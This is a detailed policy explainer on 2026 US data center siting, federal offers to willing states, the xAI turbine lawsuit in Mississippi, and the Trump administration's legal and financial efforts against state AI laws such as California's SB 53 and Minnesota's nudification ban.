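Some people oppose data centers because of what AI might do, wherever the servers are. Replying to Trump's August post, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "out-of-control technologies" would probably eliminate tens of millions of jobs and "threaten the very future of humanity". He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill in March for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. Trump dismisses these fears, and in September he insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, Raw Story reports.

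One argument for refusing is that fewer data centers would slow the development of more capable models and give researchers and governments more time to learn how to control them. On this view, the lost progress Trump warns about is the benefit of refusing.

Concern about AI affects how people see data centers, but it probably did not cause the rise in opposition in 2026. In Verasight's poll, 43.7% said they would think about job losses from AI or automation when considering a local data center, and 36.5% said they would think about AI changing society for the worse. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19, found that opposition to local data centers had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%, while views of AI had barely changed. In both surveys, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

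A single state is also unlikely to slow AI much by refusing data centers. Developers can move to a state with weaker rules, and most of the data centers a county rejects would have been used at least partly to run existing services rather than to train more dangerous models. A national moratorium would slow American companies more, but it would not bind China, so people who fear the technology itself would also want an international agreement. A state acting alone can target the most advanced models more precisely by regulating them directly.

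## What the federal government can offer a willing state

Trump promised on November 6 to "work with" willing states but named no agency, sum or date, so governors had no program to apply to. Federal agencies have several ways to help a state get data centers built, but nearly all of them predate the pledge and most of the help goes to companies.

### Legal force and follow-up

A social media post cannot create a federal program or authorize spending. The Constitution lets the Treasury pay out only what Congress has appropriated. In 1990 the Supreme Court denied a retired Navy welder disability benefits that a federal employee had wrongly told him he would keep, because no statute allowed the payment. A state that spent money relying on Trump's post would have an even weaker claim, because he promised nothing specific.

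An executive order would give a state little more to rely on. Trump's July 2025 order on data centers, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), ends with the usual disclaimer that it creates no "right or benefit" anyone can enforce against the government.

By December 5 the administration appeared to have done nothing to carry out the pledge. It had announced no order, program, grant or agreement that cited the pledge, and no meeting with governors about it. Federal work on data centers continued, including FERC's review of grid connection rules, but it had started months earlier. On November 22 a bipartisan council of governors separately issued recommendations, partly to clarify the state and federal roles in AI policy, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

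Four weeks is too short to set up a federal program, though an invitation to the White House would have taken less time. The silence is therefore only weak evidence that nothing will follow.

### Deals with governors

The most direct way for the federal government to work with a state is to make an agreement with its governor. The administration made two such agreements in 2026, but neither was binding.

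In January, all 13 governors in the grid operator PJM's region, including eight Democrats, signed a statement of principles with Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. The signers wanted PJM to hold an emergency auction by September 2026 to buy power from new plants at prices guaranteed for 15 years. Data centers would pay unless they had found their own power or agreed to use less when the grid was strained.

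Each side brought something the other lacked. The federal officials could put pressure on PJM. The governors promised to use "all available authorities" to make their utility commissions pass the cost on to new data centers, according to the text published by the National Energy Dominance Council (2026), the White House group that Burgum and Wright lead. But PJM did not sign. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) accurately states that the agreement "urges" PJM to act. By July, the EPA (2026) described it as an agreement "to drive more than $15 billion" in new power plants.

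The auction did not happen by September. In July, White House spokeswoman Taylor Rogers complained that PJM had failed to carry out the principles (Fortune, 2026). PJM then planned to take offers from September 30, but FERC only partly approved the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). FERC suspended the auction for five months. PJM now hopes to open it on March 1, 2027, and post results on May 10 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026).

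The auction may also be much smaller than planned. PJM wanted about 6,800 megawatts, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from data centers. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could be as little as 630 megawatts. At PJM's maximum average price of $555 per megawatt per day, the new plants would then receive about $128 million a year instead of $1.4 billion. A smaller auction could be good for ratepayers because it reduces the risk of paying for power plants nobody needs. The January statement also asked PJM to stop counting data centers that might never exist.

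The second agreement was the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Trump opened to governors, utilities and developers on July 23. Signers promise that data centers will not raise household electricity bills. Twenty-three governors joined, all Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). Straight Arrow's *Trump expanding pledge to keep AI data centers from costing Americans more* reports that every Republican governor had signed except those of Florida, New Hampshire and Vermont. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026).

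Those 23 states are probably the closest thing to a list of the "many States" in Trump's November post. Texas is one of them, but Governor Greg Abbott held up new data center connections 11 days after the July event. He could argue that making developers prove who pays was what he had agreed to. Trump told the governors at the event, "You have to convince your community", which suggests he saw local opposition as their problem to solve.

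### Faster federal permits

Trump's July 2025 order applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to the power lines, gas turbines and chip factories they depend on. The 500-megawatt project described earlier would qualify.

The order mostly concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. A full study can take years. Trump told agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions", which let them skip the full study for kinds of action that normally do little harm. He also wanted the federal permitting council to put data centers on its public dashboard, where agencies post a schedule for each review. The dashboard comes from a 2015 law written for large infrastructure projects.

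Trump also told the Army to consider a nationwide permit for data centers that would approve in advance small amounts of construction in wetlands. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to an existing nationwide permit for commercial buildings. That permit covers only projects that fill up to half an acre of wetland, so a hyperscale campus built on wetlands would probably still need its own permit.

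None of this speeds up state or local approvals. The order also doesn't limit faster federal reviews to projects in willing states. A developer in New York gets the same faster review as one in Mississippi, so the reviews are a poor reward for willing states.

### Federal land

Trump can offer or withhold federal land. Several statutes let the Energy Department, the Interior Department and the military lease out land, and in his July 2025 order Trump told them to offer sites for data centers, including on military bases. Officials are using federal land partly to overcome local opposition, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

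Two projects moved forward in July 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where it would build a 1-gigawatt data center with its own power source (NNSA, 2026). Nine days later, the Energy Department announced a partnership at Paducah, Kentucky, to turn a former uranium enrichment plant into a data center and gas power complex (ABC News, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, 2026). The department expects the project to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

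The land has not gone to the most willing states. Kentucky's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, had not signed the ratepayer pledge when his state got the Paducah project. Tennessee's Republican governor had signed it, but in August the Energy Department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had shifted its attention to Kentucky and Ohio. Ohio had more than a hundred local moratoriums on data centers. The department probably cares more about power lines, water and an interested developer than about a governor's enthusiasm.

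The federal government owns about 80% of Nevada, but about 2% of Texas and less than 1% of New York. Local governments cannot tax federal land, although they can usually tax a private tenant's buildings and equipment.

### Money and electricity

In the July 2025 order, Trump told the commerce secretary to start an initiative to support data centers financially. It could include "loans and loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives, and offtake agreements" (promises to buy what a project produces). Only Congress can create a tax incentive, and the rest depends on money Congress has provided.

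The Energy Department already has a large loan program, which Congress created in 2005. In November 2025 it lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Pennsylvania received no money, though it stood to gain jobs and a power plant. The department can lend only if it reasonably expects repayment, so a governor's support cannot make a financially weak project eligible. The biggest data center builders hardly need federal loans, which matter more for the power plants and transmission lines that serve data centers.

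One federal energy program resembles what Trump described in November. The Energy Department invited states to volunteer to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", where companies would make and recycle nuclear fuel. It picked Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as initial contenders, according to *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE’s Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (Patel, 2026). All five have Republican governors. States apply and the department chooses among them, which the pledge seems to promise for data centers. But new reactors are unlikely to power many data centers before the 2030s.

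Wright can act faster in an emergency. The Federal Power Act lets him order a power plant to keep running for up to 90 days at a time, and in May 2025 he used that power to stop a Michigan coal plant from closing. These orders keep old plants open at other customers' expense and add no new supply.

### The Mississippi turbine case

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has already received federal help of a different kind. In April 2026 the NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the complaint, the turbines power Colossus 2, an xAI data center just across the state line in Memphis. The plaintiffs allege that xAI is running dozens of them illegally, ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026) reports. They want a court to shut the turbines down until xAI has the required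 permits and pollution controls. They also seek penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation, or about $45 million a year, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports.

The NAACP could sue because the Clean Air Act allows "citizen suits", in which private parties enforce the law against a polluter when regulators do not. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that the temporary turbines did not need permits, and the EPA had brought no case.

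On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against xAI and have it dismissed. Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join but could not end the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). She wrote that Congress had specified one way for the government to block a citizen suit, which was to bring its own case against the polluter and pursue it diligently. She found the government's national security argument irrelevant to its request.

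Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It wants Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". The government argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, so that branch must be free not to enforce it. It also argues that the plaintiffs are doing the government's job, because the penalties would go to the Treasury, not the NAACP. The filing quotes a Pentagon official who called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's AI model, "a matter of paramount national security", and a letter in which Reeves warned that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

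The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that citizen suits are often a community's last resort when regulators fail to act, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Under the government's theory, an administration that refused to enforce the law could also stop anyone else from enforcing it, which would make citizen suits useless when people need them most.

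Brown has sided with the plaintiffs so far. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on October 30 she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss and held that the citizen suit provision "does not violate Article II of the Constitution", the article on presidential power. She also rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), the plaintiffs said courts had "repeatedly rejected" such attempts by xAI and the Justice Department. Brown had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

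The government's argument has a better chance on appeal than these rulings suggest. The appeals court refused to pause the case but has not ruled on the argument, and in 2023 three Supreme Court justices expressed doubts about a similar law that lets private people sue over fraud against the government. If the Justice Department won, a president could protect data centers in willing states from citizen suits under federal pollution laws, at almost no cost and without a vote in Congress. Neighbors could still sue under state law.

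### Why Washington has to ask

Federal officials have to persuade governors because they cannot order state officials to carry out federal policy. The Supreme Court bases this rule against "commandeering" on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves for the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

The leading case also involved something few people wanted nearby, low-level radioactive waste such as contaminated gloves and filters. In 1985 Congress tried to make every state arrange for the disposal of its own waste. A state that failed would have to take ownership of the waste and pay for any harm it caused. New York sued, and in 1992 the Supreme Court struck down that penalty but let Congress reward cooperative states with money. Five years later the court applied the same limit to county officials, ruling that Congress could not make local sheriffs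 run background checks on gun buyers.

Therefore, neither Trump nor Congress can order Texas's environmental agency to issue a data center permit. Congress could create a federal permit that overrides state permits, as it did for interstate gas pipelines, but it has never done so for data centers.

### A federal site in an unwilling state

Suppose the Energy Department leased part of Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, to a company that wanted to build a 200-megawatt data center, large enough to fall under New York's pause on permits. The department listed Brookhaven among 16 possible sites for AI data centers in April 2025, but it chose other sites first.

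The town would probably have no say. States cannot regulate the federal government's own activities unless Congress lets them. In a 1987 case, the Supreme Court also assumed, without deciding, that local land use plans do not bind private companies on federal land.

State environmental rules would still apply. In that 1987 case the court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. In 1976 it had ruled that federal installations in Kentucky did not need state air permits, but Congress then changed the Clean Air Act so that they do. The Brookhaven data center's backup generators would need a permit from the same state agency that is carrying out the pause, and Trump could not order that agency to end it. The EPA could try to take over air permitting from New York, but it would first have to show that the state was running its program badly, which would probably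 take longer than the one-year pause.

The company would also need electricity, and the state owns Long Island's main utility, the Long Island Power Authority. If the company built its own power plant instead, it would need more air permits from the same agency. Federal land would help most where the state supports a project but the town opposes it, because the zoning board is then the main obstacle.

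### Whether Congress has to agree

Trump can favor willing states within programs Congress has already created, without new permission from Congress. When several sites are suitable, an agency can usually choose the one where the governor will cooperate, since the project is more likely to succeed there. The Constitution does not require federal spending to be uniform across the country, as it does for certain federal taxes. The agency must still follow the criteria in the statute and explain its choice, or a court can overturn the decision.

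Congress would have to approve anything new, such as a fund that pays states for each data center they accept. Taking existing grants away from unwilling states raises similar problems, as the dispute over BEAD broadband money shows.

The January agreement with the PJM governors did not need Congress's approval. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts between states, but the Supreme Court applies this requirement only to agreements that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. The January agreement does not do that, because it is a nonbinding statement that two cabinet secretaries also signed.

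Trump would have a weaker legal case if he favored states by party. In January 2026 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Energy Department had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by canceling clean energy grants in states that had voted against Trump. Choosing states by their willingness to host data centers is easier to defend, because willingness affects whether a project can succeed. But if only states with Republican governors received help, a city or company denied help in another state could argue that willingness was a pretext.

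Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, could also try to limit this help through the annual spending bills. Trump could veto those bills, but the agencies need the money in them to pay the staff who run their loan and leasing programs.

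## What the president can do against state AI laws without Congress

When Trump offered in November 2026 to work with willing states, his administration had spent almost eleven months trying to weaken state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration used lawsuits, threats to withhold grants, and new interpretations of existing federal statutes. By the end of November, it had apparently won no court rulings against a state AI law, though it may have discouraged some states from passing new ones.

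### The laws in dispute

California, New York and Illinois regulate the few companies that build the most advanced models, often called frontier models. Colorado regulates the much larger number of businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and they can't punish employees who warn of grave dangers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. These larger developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require developers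 to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also covers only the largest developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has a similar law, Senate Bill 315. Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that California's law is by most accounts a light burden, because every frontier developer already publishes the kind of safety protocols it requires.

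Colorado's 2024 act covered AI used in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Companies that made or used this AI had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or results based on traits such as race or sex. They also had to keep extensive records of their efforts.

Those duties never took effect. On May 14, 2026, about six weeks before they were due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

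### A plan that depends on a missing list

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he repeats his complaint about 50 sets of state rules and adds that states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models and sometimes regulate beyond their own borders. He asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress and, in the meantime, gave federal agencies several ways to pressure the states.

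Much of the plan depends on a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to compile. The list itself would have no legal force, but states with laws on it were to lose broadband money. Once the list was published, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would also have 90 days to start considering a national rule.

Commerce had not announced a list by April 24, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's main federal moves does not mention one, so the department had probably still not finished. Axios noted that agencies had little time to write new policies that would survive in court. A published list might also give the states on it something specific to sue over.

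California's law could be on the list. A leaked draft of the order criticized it by name, but the final version criticized only Colorado's act. Bullock thought this change lowered the chance that the administration would target California's law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Colorado has since replaced its act.

### Suing the states

The Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo dated January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it can do so without waiting for the list. A separate group coordinates the department's own enforcement in AI cases, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), published on the day of the pledge.

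In his order, Trump suggests arguing that state AI laws violate the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from the clause that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has done nothing, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. A state that imposed safety rules only on out-of-state AI companies would probably violate it, but California's law applies equally to developers in San Francisco and Seattle.

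The main obstacle for the task force is a 2023 Supreme Court decision on a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The court rejected pork producers' challenge to the law, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. Bullock reads the decision to mean that a state generally violates the dormant commerce clause only when it deliberately favors its own businesses.

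Critics of state AI laws prefer a 1970 case, in which the court struck down an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Under that decision, courts can strike down even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws like New York's are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that New York's legislature should make that policy judgment, and he doubts a federal judge would overrule it.

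He may be a little too confident. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota kept a state law on generic drug prices blocked because the law probably regulated sales "wholly outside of Minnesota". A company that trains its models in Texas could make a similar argument against a California law, though California would answer that the company offers those models to Californians. The drug decision also does not bind the federal courts in California, New York, Illinois or Colorado.

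A free speech argument might do better against California's law, because the law requires companies to publish information. In 2024 the appeals court that covers California blocked part of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. But those reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects, while safety reports mostly concern tests and procedures. Courts are generally more willing to let a state require factual disclosures from businesses.

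The order also mentions state laws that conflict with existing federal regulations. The federal government has issued few binding rules on AI, so state laws have little to conflict with.

### Colorado and Minnesota

Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 act, and the Justice Department joined the case. Polis signed the replacement before any court had ruled. The administration therefore got much of what it wanted in Colorado but no precedent to use against another state.

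The lawsuit was probably only partly responsible. Polis had criticized the act ever since he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once. According to Bullock, Polis disliked the act so much that he supported federal preemption of state AI laws as a way to get rid of it.

In Minnesota, the Justice Department opposed a far more popular law. In May 2026 the state banned AI "nudification", which turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. Legislators approved the ban 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Whoever controls the website, app or software can face a penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can seek damages.

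xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. It also objects that a company can be liable without knowing what a user has made, Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The company says its own policies already forbid users to make such images of real people without consent.

On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give a court its views without becoming a party. It argued that Minnesota's ban goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the ban. Going further than federal law does not invalidate a state law unless Congress meant to bar stricter state laws, which the department would have to show.

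On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban while the case continued. xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed, and he took the delay as a sign that the company did not face urgent harm. He also found that the public interest favored the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional argument, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits against state AI laws.

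xAI appealed, and Frank then refused to suspend the ban during the appeal, according to Miller (2026) in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, published on September 9. xAI's three-month delay may also hurt it in the appeals court. In February that court let Minnesota keep enforcing its ban on political deepfakes because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI waited much less time, so it still has an argument.

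On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

The order does little to protect state child safety laws, as the Minnesota case also shows. Trump exempted these laws from the legislation he asked his advisers to draft but not from the task force's lawsuits, as Bullock pointed out in 2025. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, defends the nudification ban partly as a protection against sexual images of children, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

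### Broadband money

Trump's largest financial threat is to deny states with onerous AI laws the leftover money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places that lack it. About $21 billion remained after the administration pushed states toward cheaper projects in 2025. Under the original rules, states could spend leftover money on related services such as job training and telehealth.

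He justifies the condition by arguing that conflicting state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI services that depend on fast networks. Bullock finds this argument hard to take seriously because requiring an AI company to publish a safety plan has almost no effect on anyone laying cable.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was also supposed to issue this condition by March 11. On June 30 its head, Arielle Roth, told Congress that the agency had made "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On September 3 NTIA let states use some of the leftover money to connect homes that earlier rounds had missed, but it again put off the question of AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*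 (2026).

The new round could use $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, according to an early New York Law School estimate cited in StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. At the end of September, states were still waiting to learn how they could spend it, Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

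In early November, California took $1.4 billion in BEAD money without accepting the administration's view of the terms. It told the Commerce Department in a letter that the grant agreement was vague and did not override state law. The administration was not giving the letter much weight, according to Neenan (2026) in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. The state wanted to protect its rules on internet and telephone companies, not its AI laws, but it could use the same approach to defend Senate Bill 53.

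### When a condition on a grant is lawful

The federal government often attaches conditions to grants. In 1984 Congress told states to set a drinking age of 21 or lose 5% of their highway money, and in 1987 the Supreme Court upheld the condition. Under that decision, a condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to, and it must relate to the purpose of the money. It also cannot make the state violate the Constitution or put so much money at risk that the state has no real choice. The drinking age was related to highways because teenagers were driving to states where they could drink legally.

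Congress also has to impose the condition itself or give an agency the power to do so. Trump's plan is most vulnerable on this point, because Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states and did not mention AI laws. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told Roth at the June hearing that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

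In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar condition, which would have required recipients of transportation grants to help enforce immigration law. According to Bullock, the court found that the Transportation Department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated constitutional limits on federal spending.

States would face extra obstacles in a case about BEAD. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions about the program from the law that usually lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions. Someone who sues under the BEAD statute must generally show corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could try to avoid that requirement by arguing that NTIA acted outside the statute altogether, but courts only occasionally accept such arguments. Bullock still gives the states "at least a decent chance".

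Bullock also thinks the states could plausibly argue that the threat is coercive, but the amounts weaken that argument. When the Supreme Court found a funding threat coercive in 2012, states stood to lose all their Medicaid money, worth more than 10% of a typical state's budget. The highway money in the drinking age case was less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget.

California's original BEAD allocation was about $1.86 billion. The state has accepted $1.4 billion, so it could still lose perhaps $460 million, a one-time loss equal to about 0.15% of its annual budget. Louisiana, a much poorer state that is eager for data centers, could lose roughly $850 million, also a one-time loss, equal to between 1% and 2% of its annual budget.

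The threat is therefore likely to work best on states that already tend to agree with Trump. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, made this point during a 2025 fight over state AI laws. They argued that California and New York could afford to give up the money and keep their laws, while small conservative states with large rural populations needed it.

Trump also told every federal agency to consider similar conditions for its discretionary grants, which it has some freedom to award or refuse, but he set no deadline. These grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments. A state with an AI law the administration objects to could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Some agencies may have enough discretion to demand this, but most of the grants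 probably have too little to do with AI to justify the condition.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, it proposed a policy statement that would apply this ban to conduct required by some state AI laws. The FTC argues that people expect accurate answers from AI, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers a model toward an ideological goal. It says this can be deceptive even if the company does it to obey a state law.

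The FTC (2026) argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Preemption is implied when a court concludes that a state law and a federal law cannot operate together, even though Congress never wrote that it was overriding state law. A company might be unable to satisfy both the state and the FTC, in which case a valid federal law would prevail.

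An employer's program for sorting job applications might learn from years of past decisions to rank women lower than equally qualified men. Colorado's 2024 act would have required reasonable care to prevent that. Adjusting the rankings makes them more accurate if the program was underrating women, though the FTC worries that it would make them less truthful. Bullock, who calls the 2024 act "a pretty bad law", found no requirement in it that appeared to force a model to produce anything untrue.

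The FTC also weakens its own case by accepting that an honest explanation of a model's aims may prevent deception, in a passage Compliance Alliance reprinted in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). If an employer can comply with both the state and federal laws by explaining how its program works, the laws don't conflict in the strict sense. The FTC could still argue, under a looser test, that the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted.

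EPIC replied in comments filed on July 31 that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law". The digital rights group EFF (2026), in comments filed with allies, agreed that the agency had exceeded its powers. EFF also argued that the government would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI answers are accurate enough.

EPIC is right about the proposed statement, which the law firm Steptoe describes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* as guidance, not a binding rule. EPIC's claim is too broad if it also covers formal FTC rules, which can override state laws that directly conflict with them. A company could still cite the statement when suing a state, and a judge might find its reasoning persuasive. But Bullock knows of no case in which the FTC has used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection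 law.

Colorado's rewrite makes the theory harder to apply. The new version uses existing state and federal civil rights laws as its standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. If changing a model to meet that standard is deceptive, changing it to comply with the federal Civil Rights Act would seem deceptive too. At the end of November, the FTC's statement was still a proposal.

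The theory also does not apply to the main requirements in California and New York, because those states require developers to file reports, not to change a model's answers. For laws like these, Trump asked the FCC to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates telecommunications and has never claimed much authority over how companies develop AI. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports preempting state AI laws, calls the attempt to do it through the FCC "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FCC's deadline depends on the Commerce Department's list, so the countdown has probably not started.

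### Pressure that needs no court

The administration may have had more success lobbying state legislators. Axios reported in April that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states about AI bills it disliked. In February, for example, it opposed a Utah bill that would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill, sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, did not pass.

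*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that 29 states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026. It suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws. This is hard to establish because nobody knows how many states would have passed laws without that pressure.

States can also act against AI companies without AI-specific laws. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under general consumer protection laws, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. Executive Order 14365 targets "State AI laws", so these suits could continue even if every part of Trump's plan succeeded.

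### Hosting data centers while regulating AI

A state can legally accept Trump's offer on data centers and still regulate AI. The November pledge does not require a state to repeal anything, and the order does not punish a state for having data centers. Trump also exempted most state data center rules from the preemption proposal he asked his advisers to draft.

Utah's Republican governor signed Trump's ratepayer pledge, and the Energy Department chose the state as a contender for one of its nuclear campuses. But in the same year, the White House worked against Fiefia's bill. Utah also kept its existing AI laws, including a 2024 law that requires some businesses to tell customers when they are talking to AI.

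A state would have more trouble being both if federal agencies started using grants as leverage. An agency could offer money for power lines to new data centers on the condition that the state stop enforcing its AI laws. Some governors could not guarantee that, because voters in most states elect the attorney general separately, often from the other party. In Minnesota, victims of nudification could still sue even if the state stopped enforcing its ban.

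The Justice Department supported xAI in the Mississippi turbine case, where the governor was on the same side, but it also supported xAI against the state in Colorado and Minnesota. This record suggests that a governor who welcomes a company's data center cannot assume Washington will side with the state when the state regulates that company. A written federal agreement that the state's AI laws would not affect its grants would offer some protection, but Trump has not proposed one.

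## Preemption by Congress and its limits

Congress could override AI laws in all 50 states with a single sentence of legislation, whereas the Justice Department has to challenge them one at a time and a state can turn down a grant to keep its law. Members of Congress have tried several times since May 2025 but had not succeeded by the end of November 2026. The main proposals also leave states almost entirely free to refuse data centers.

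### Why it takes Congress

Only Congress can broadly override state AI laws, because it has given no federal agency general authority over AI. It can do so under its power to regulate trade between states, which covers nearly everything an AI company sells.

The rule against commandeering state governments also limits Congress here. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states legalizing sports betting, because Congress was giving orders to state legislatures instead of regulating the betting business. The court contrasted the ban with a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airline fares. That law is also phrased as an order to states, but its effect is to give airlines a right to set their own prices.

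A law that freed AI developers from state rules would probably count as the airline kind. The riskiest version, which Congress tried first, would be a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

### The two failures of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium spared generally applicable laws, such as a fraud statute that applies whether or not someone uses AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as replacing all the other state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

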